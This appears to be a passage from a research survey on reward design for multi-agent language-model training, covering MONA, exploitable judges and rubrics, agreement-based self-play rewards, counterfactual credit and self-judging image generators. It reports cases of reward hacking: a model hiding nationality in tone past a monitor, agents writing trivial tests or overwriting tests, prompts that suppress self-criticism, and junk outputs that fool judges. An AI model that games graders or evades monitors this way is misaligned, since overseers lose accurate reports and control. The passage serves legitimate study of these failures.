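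Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method along these lines at Google DeepMind. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward and all the rewards that follow. MONA credits step $i$ only with its own reward and an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{j \ge i} r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_i + r_i^{\text{approval}}$$

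When grading a step, the overseer can consider its likely effects but must not use what actually happens afterwards. This rule is meant to stop multi-step reward hacking, where an early step sets up a later one so that together they earn a reward the designer didn't intend.

In one experiment, a model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote a program to pass them. A judge graded the tests for correctness but not for coverage. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, which made the reward for passing them easy to earn. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. In a second experiment, set in a small grid world, an agent with ordinary training learned to block a camera so that it could score twice, while the agent trained with MONA scored once, as intended.

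The third experiment resembles a system with two components. A model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten text. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision, and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that checked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decisions.

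Farquhar and colleagues then tried computing the approval by giving each rewritten application to a frozen decision-maker and scoring its decision. This is a utility reward, and the hidden signal returned. The frozen model couldn't learn a code, but it already responded to tone. They warn that even a forecast of the outcome can cause this problem if the forecaster detects the signal and the overseer doesn't. The local rewards in OPTIMAS carry the same risk because they use outcomes to learn which messages help.

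MONA loses some performance because a step earns little reward if the overseer can't see why it would help. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first thought was a blunder. In the loan experiment, MONA lost the accuracy that came from using nationality, as intended. The researchers didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, for which they expected better monitoring to be enough. MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacking within a single step. For example, an overseer who asks only whether a critique will help the solver would approve one that gives away the answer.

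Task performance may suffer more when the overseer is itself a trained model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the grid world's exact approval with learned approval. The best version produced no reward hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with exact approval. Heath attributes this mainly to too little training, since the run had 1,536 training steps and the original had about a million. It is therefore unclear how much learned approval itself reduces performance.

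### Grades that rise without better messages

Grading a message directly requires a standard for what makes it good. If no answer key can provide that standard, a designer can ask people for examples, write a list of criteria or use a judge model, but a component can learn to exploit any of these.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewarded a model for writing critiques that matched human ones. When the reward counted how many human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. A reward that also penalised extra points worked for longer, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques, and its reward for correct final judgements fell. *ScalePRM* (2025) similarly found that basing rewards partly on the share of correct steps led models to split simple operations into many small ones.

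A stronger judge reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, with a judge checking each answer against a list of criteria. The judge graded final answers, but intermediate messages can be graded the same way. The researchers measured the false credit rate, which is the share of criteria newly marked as met by the judge that three stronger models all rejected. In medicine, this rate rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Even with a strong judge, the list of criteria left gaps. Judges without the list preferred the answers from before training, because the trained model covered more points but was less accurate and less concise.

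One safeguard is to use direct grades only as penalties. In *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a judge looked for repeated attempts to fix and retry, but an agent could satisfy it by running the same test command several times. *Lean4AgenticRL* therefore added rule-based checks for such tricks, each scored −1 or 0, so an agent can't accumulate reward from them.

A more accurate judge isn't always a better source of reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that gave true-or-false verdicts with judges that rated answers from 0 to 10. Ratings led to better-trained models in 10 of 16 comparisons, which could easily be chance. With the stronger of two judges, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, even though they were less accurate than the verdicts. A likely reason is that when all eight sampled answers meet a criterion, a true-or-false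 judge grades them the same, but ratings can still separate the better ones, which gives GRPO more to learn from. Lower accuracy did coincide with worse-trained models when a judge assessed all the criteria in one call instead of separately. Its accuracy dropped in seven of eight settings, and the trained models did better in only 6 of 16 comparisons.

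## What happens when the final score is itself flawed?

A designer who avoids grading messages directly still has to grade the final answer, and a utility reward passes every error in that grade back to the roles that wrote the messages. If a judge model gives high scores to broken code with confident comments, a planner can raise its own reward by asking the coder for confident comments.

### Which errors do the most harm?

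Suppose a grader accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. If the downstream component truly succeeds with probability $U(m)$ after message $m$, the message earns an average reward of

$$\hat U(m) = a\,U(m) + b\,\big(1 - U(m)\big) = b + (a - b)\,U(m)$$

As long as $a$ is larger than $b$ and neither depends on the message, the errors only weaken the signal. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.4$, messages with success rates of 60% and 40% receive average rewards of 0.7 and 0.6, so the better message still gets the higher reward on average.

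A flawed grader does harm mainly when a message affects which wrong answers it accepts. Suppose the grader accepts every working program. After a plan that asks for simple code, the coder succeeds 60% of the time and the grader accepts 30% of the failures, so the plan's average reward is 0.72. After a plan that asks for confident comments, the coder succeeds 50% of the time but the grader accepts 80% of the failures, so the average reward is 0.90.

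Biddulph and Carroll (2026) produced messages of this kind in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. One language model repeatedly rewrote the instructions for a frozen executor after seeing the executor's attempts and rewards. In one task, the executor had to link two words through common phrases and list possible objections to each link. The grader also read the objections, so honest self-criticism lowered the grade. Instructions that raised the reward often told the executor to avoid criticism or to assert that every link was valid. Across three tasks, the measured reward generally rose while a separate measure of what the researchers wanted fell. Deleting the offending instructions lowered the measured reward and raised the separate measure.

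The experiment searched over prompts rather than using reinforcement learning, and in most runs the researchers asked the rewriting model to look for exploits. It therefore shows that such messages can raise the score, but not how often a trained planner would discover them.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examines how a single model trained with GRPO discovers tricks that fool judge models. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer to a mathematics problem. In all 12 main runs where such a trick spread, the first to spread was the one with the highest product of the model's rate of producing it before GRPO and the judge's rate of accepting it. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified the first trick in only 6 of the 12. The researchers had added the tricks to the model's fine-tuning data because the original model produced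 them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. In a system with several roles, an upstream message could similarly prompt the downstream model to use a trick it would rarely try by itself.

The tricks spread only on hard problems, where an accepted trick is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO gives it a large advantage.

Programs that check answers have flaws too. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes coding agents that overwrite their tests, and reasoning models that satisfy a checker without doing the intended reasoning. Even an accurate score doesn't fully make up for a poor grade used alongside it. When *Correct Is Not Enough* replaced its trained quality score with one from a general-purpose judge, average performance fell from 54.9% to 51.5%, even though half the reward still came directly from the executor's results.

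### Can agreement replace an answer key?

Some self-play systems have no answer key and reward a solver for giving the same answer across repeated attempts. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) compared this reward with one based on running code. One 4-billion-parameter model was trained as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the output in 16 separate attempts. Under the code-based reward, an attempt earns 1 if it matches the program's real output, while under the agreement reward it earns the share of the 16 attempts that agree with it.

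The proposer earns more when the solver fails, as in *Absolute Zero*. The researchers judged failure against either the real output or the output the proposer had claimed. They also switched on or off a data filter that admitted a program to the training pool only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice.

Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small language for integer arithmetic, in which every valid program has exactly one output. The table gives accuracy on test problems in both languages:

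| Proposer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Filter | Python (%) | Small language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | – | – | 14 | 53 |
| Real output | Real output | On | 71 | 61 |
| Real output | Agreement | On | 67 | 63 |
| Claimed output | Agreement | On | 67 | 60 |
| Real output | Real output | Off | 0.2 | 50 |
| Claimed output | Real output | Off | 0.6 | 58 |
| Real output | Agreement | Off | 0.2 | 38 |
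| Claimed output | Agreement | Off | 0.7 | 18 |

In Python, all four combinations without the filter collapsed. When the solver's reward came from agreement, its 16 answers converged on the same wrong output. Every answer then earned the maximum reward, so GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. Within about 200 steps, the solver's average reward was close to 1 and its true accuracy was close to 0.

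Checking predictions against the real output also failed when the proposer wrote programs whose output varied between runs, for example because it depended on Python's randomised hashing. The recorded output is only one of several possible outputs, so a sensible prediction can count as wrong. The proposer's reward made this worse, because unpredictable programs are an easy way to make the solver fail.

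The small language has no unpredictable outputs, so using it separates the two effects. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for matching the real output stayed near their starting accuracy, while those rewarded for agreement fell well below it. With 150 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 4 points. With the filter, the choice of reward made little difference in either language.

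Pu and colleagues conclude that filtering the data matters more than grounding the reward. That fits the Python results, but in the small language the solver's reward determined whether training without the filter did harm. The filter also runs the code, so even the successful agreement-based systems relied on an outside check that each question had a definite answer. The filter didn't provide the solver with that answer.

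A partly effective filter can hide the problem for a while. Pu and colleagues let a fraction of the invalid programs through while rewarding the solver for agreement. When 5% got through, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when 20% got through, but only 0.4% when 40% did. At 40%, accuracy on a broader set of tests was still 33%, slightly above the starting level, so an average over many tasks would have hidden the collapse.

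The exact thresholds are uncertain. In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let 5% through, and accuracy ended at 48%, compared with 67% when the same leak was present from the start. Unless a late leak is more harmful than an early one, results must vary a good deal between runs.

How often the majority answer is wrong depends on the task. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models on questions about videos, compared majority votes with answers computed by code. The vote would have given the wrong label to 52.5% of 7,420 groups of eight answers. In 14.8% of the groups, all eight answers agreed on the same wrong option, so discarding questions with low agreement wouldn't have removed them. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, notes that training on majority votes can improve a model at first and then lead to collapse.

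### Does the credit rule affect how a team exploits its grader?

If the grader can't be fixed, dividing the credit differently might still limit the damage. Park (2026) tested this idea in *Strong Sub-Agents in a Monitored “Private” Channel Under a Weak RL Supervisor*, a solo student project for a Stanford course. Three agents, each an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its own adapter, discuss a programming task and submit code. A frozen 3-billion-parameter model reads the discussion and the code and gives a grade from 0 to 1. Unit tests check whether the code works, but training never uses their results.

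Park compared three credit rules. The agents received the team's grade, individual grades from the same small model, or counterfactual credit based on how the team's grade changed when one agent's contribution was sampled again. The table shows results on 50 unfamiliar tasks after 240 training steps, with standard errors over five runs:

| Credit rule | True pass rate | Grade | Grade minus pass rate |
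|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.12 | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| Shared reward | 0.50 ± 0.06 | 0.75 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.07 |
| Individual grades | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.73 ± 0.01 | 0.25 ± 0.02 |
| Counterfactual credit | 0.60 ± 0.03 | 0.63 ± 0.03 | 0.03 ± 0.05 |

The grader was lenient. Its average grade was 0.73 for working programs and 0.61 for broken ones. About half of all programs failed, and roughly four fifths of those still got at least 0.5. In one case, the grader praised the team's "discussion and peer review" even though the code failed its tests.

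Park concludes that counterfactual credit nearly eliminates this kind of reward hacking. The gap between grade and pass rate is 0.22 smaller with counterfactual credit than with the shared reward, of which 0.10 comes from a higher pass rate and 0.12 from a lower grade. The difference in pass rates is only about one and a half times its standard error. The lower grade is harder to interpret, because training was supposed to raise the grade.

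In theory, counterfactual credit shouldn't have this effect. Subtracting a counterfactual score leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and the proofs in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* and *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) don't require the reward to be accurate. An agent trained on proper counterfactual credit therefore still learns to raise a flawed grade, perhaps with less noise.

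Finer credit also didn't help in a related experiment. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained single agents in small grid worlds. In one of them, a shortcut earned more observed reward but broke a hidden safety rule. The agent still took the shortcut when training compared individual actions taken from the same state, in addition to the usual comparison of whole runs. The researchers attribute this to the agent never trying the safe route, which left nothing for finer credit to reinforce. Unlike Park's experiment, theirs concerned credit over time rather than across components.

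The proofs also don't cover the rule that Park describes. His program first computes a GRPO advantage from the team's grade, then multiplies it by each agent's credit. Under the shared reward, the multiplier is the grade itself, which is never negative, so the advantage keeps its sign. Counterfactual credit can be negative. Suppose the average grade in a group is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1:

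| Team's grade | Grade with one agent's message resampled | Agent's credit | Team's advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.7 | +0.1 | +1 | +0.1 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | −0.1 | +1 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −1 | +0.1 |

The update makes a message that raised the grade less likely (third row) and a message that lowered the grade more likely (last row). When the resampled grade equals the group's average, the product is the squared distance from that average divided by the standard deviation, which is positive for both unusually good and unusually bad messages. If the program works as described, the counterfactual version pushes less consistently towards a high grade.

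Weaker optimisation of the grade could explain part of the result. Between steps 120 and 240, the counterfactual team's pass rate on unfamiliar tasks stayed at 0.60 while its gap shrank from 0.10 to 0.03, so its grade must have fallen. Replacing one trained agent with the untrained model never changed a team's average grade by more than 0.03, which suggests that many of the credits were small or mostly noise. Park doesn't report how an untrained team does on the unfamiliar tasks, so 0.60 could be an improvement or a smaller decline than the other teams had.

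The counterfactual team also appears to have learned something useful, since its true pass rate on the training tasks rose by 0.13, nearly as much as the 0.15 rise under the shared reward. Weak optimisation of the grade is compatible with this improvement but doesn't explain it.

A control with shuffled credits would help show whether the counterfactual information caused the gap. Each agent would receive a counterfactual credit drawn at random from another run, which would keep the sizes and signs of the credits but remove their connection to what the agent did. If the gap stayed near 0.03, the counterfactual information wasn't responsible. A second version should use the counterfactual credit in place of the advantage, as the theory assumes. Both should be compared with the shared reward at checkpoints that earn the same grade, alongside an untrained team. A higher true pass rate at the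 same grade would be good evidence that the credit rule itself reduces reward hacking.

### When training changes the grader

Park's grader stayed frozen, but in systems such as *Multi-Agent Evolve* the judge shares its weights with the roles it grades, so an update meant to improve an answer can also change the judge. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) measured this in a model that generates images and also judges how well they match the prompt. The two roles aren't linked by a chain of messages, but the judge's errors reach the generator in the same way.

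The researchers compared a frozen copy of the judge with one that shared the generator's changing weights. In both cases, the judge's scores rose while scores from three separate image-rating models fell. Scores on GenEval, which tests whether images show what the prompt asks for, fell by 7.6 points with the frozen judge and 9.4 with the shared one. The images still looked normal but no longer matched their prompts, as when a white truck became a van.

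Chen and Pan checked whether the shared judge had deteriorated by having it score the same pairs of good and bad images throughout training. At first, it had an 81% chance of ranking a random good image above a random bad one. That chance fell to 63% for the shared judge but stayed at 81% for the frozen one. Freezing therefore prevents training from altering the judge, but the generator can still exploit errors the judge already makes.

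A frozen judge also becomes less useful as the generator changes. Its rank correlation with the separate rating models fell from 0.76 to 0.18 during training. Retraining the judge on its own labels for newer images brought only brief recoveries, each weaker than the last.

Occasional outside scores worked much better. In the next experiment, the judge changed with the generator for 250 steps and then stayed fixed. The table shows the effect of adding scores from the separate rating models for one image in 16:

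| Source of reward | GenEval (%) | Seconds per training step |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.5 | – |
| Model's own judge | 44.9 | 2.5 |
| Own judge, with outside scores for 1 in 16 images | 54.4 | 2.6 |
| Full method, with outside scores for about 1 in 16 images | 60.2 | 2.9 |
| Separate judge for every image | 56.0 | 10.4 |

The full method also has the model's own judge score noisy versions of each image, and it concentrates the outside scores where the judge appears to have drifted most. A KL penalty was a poor substitute, because the outside ratings still fell when it was weak enough to allow learning, and the model learned little when it was stronger.
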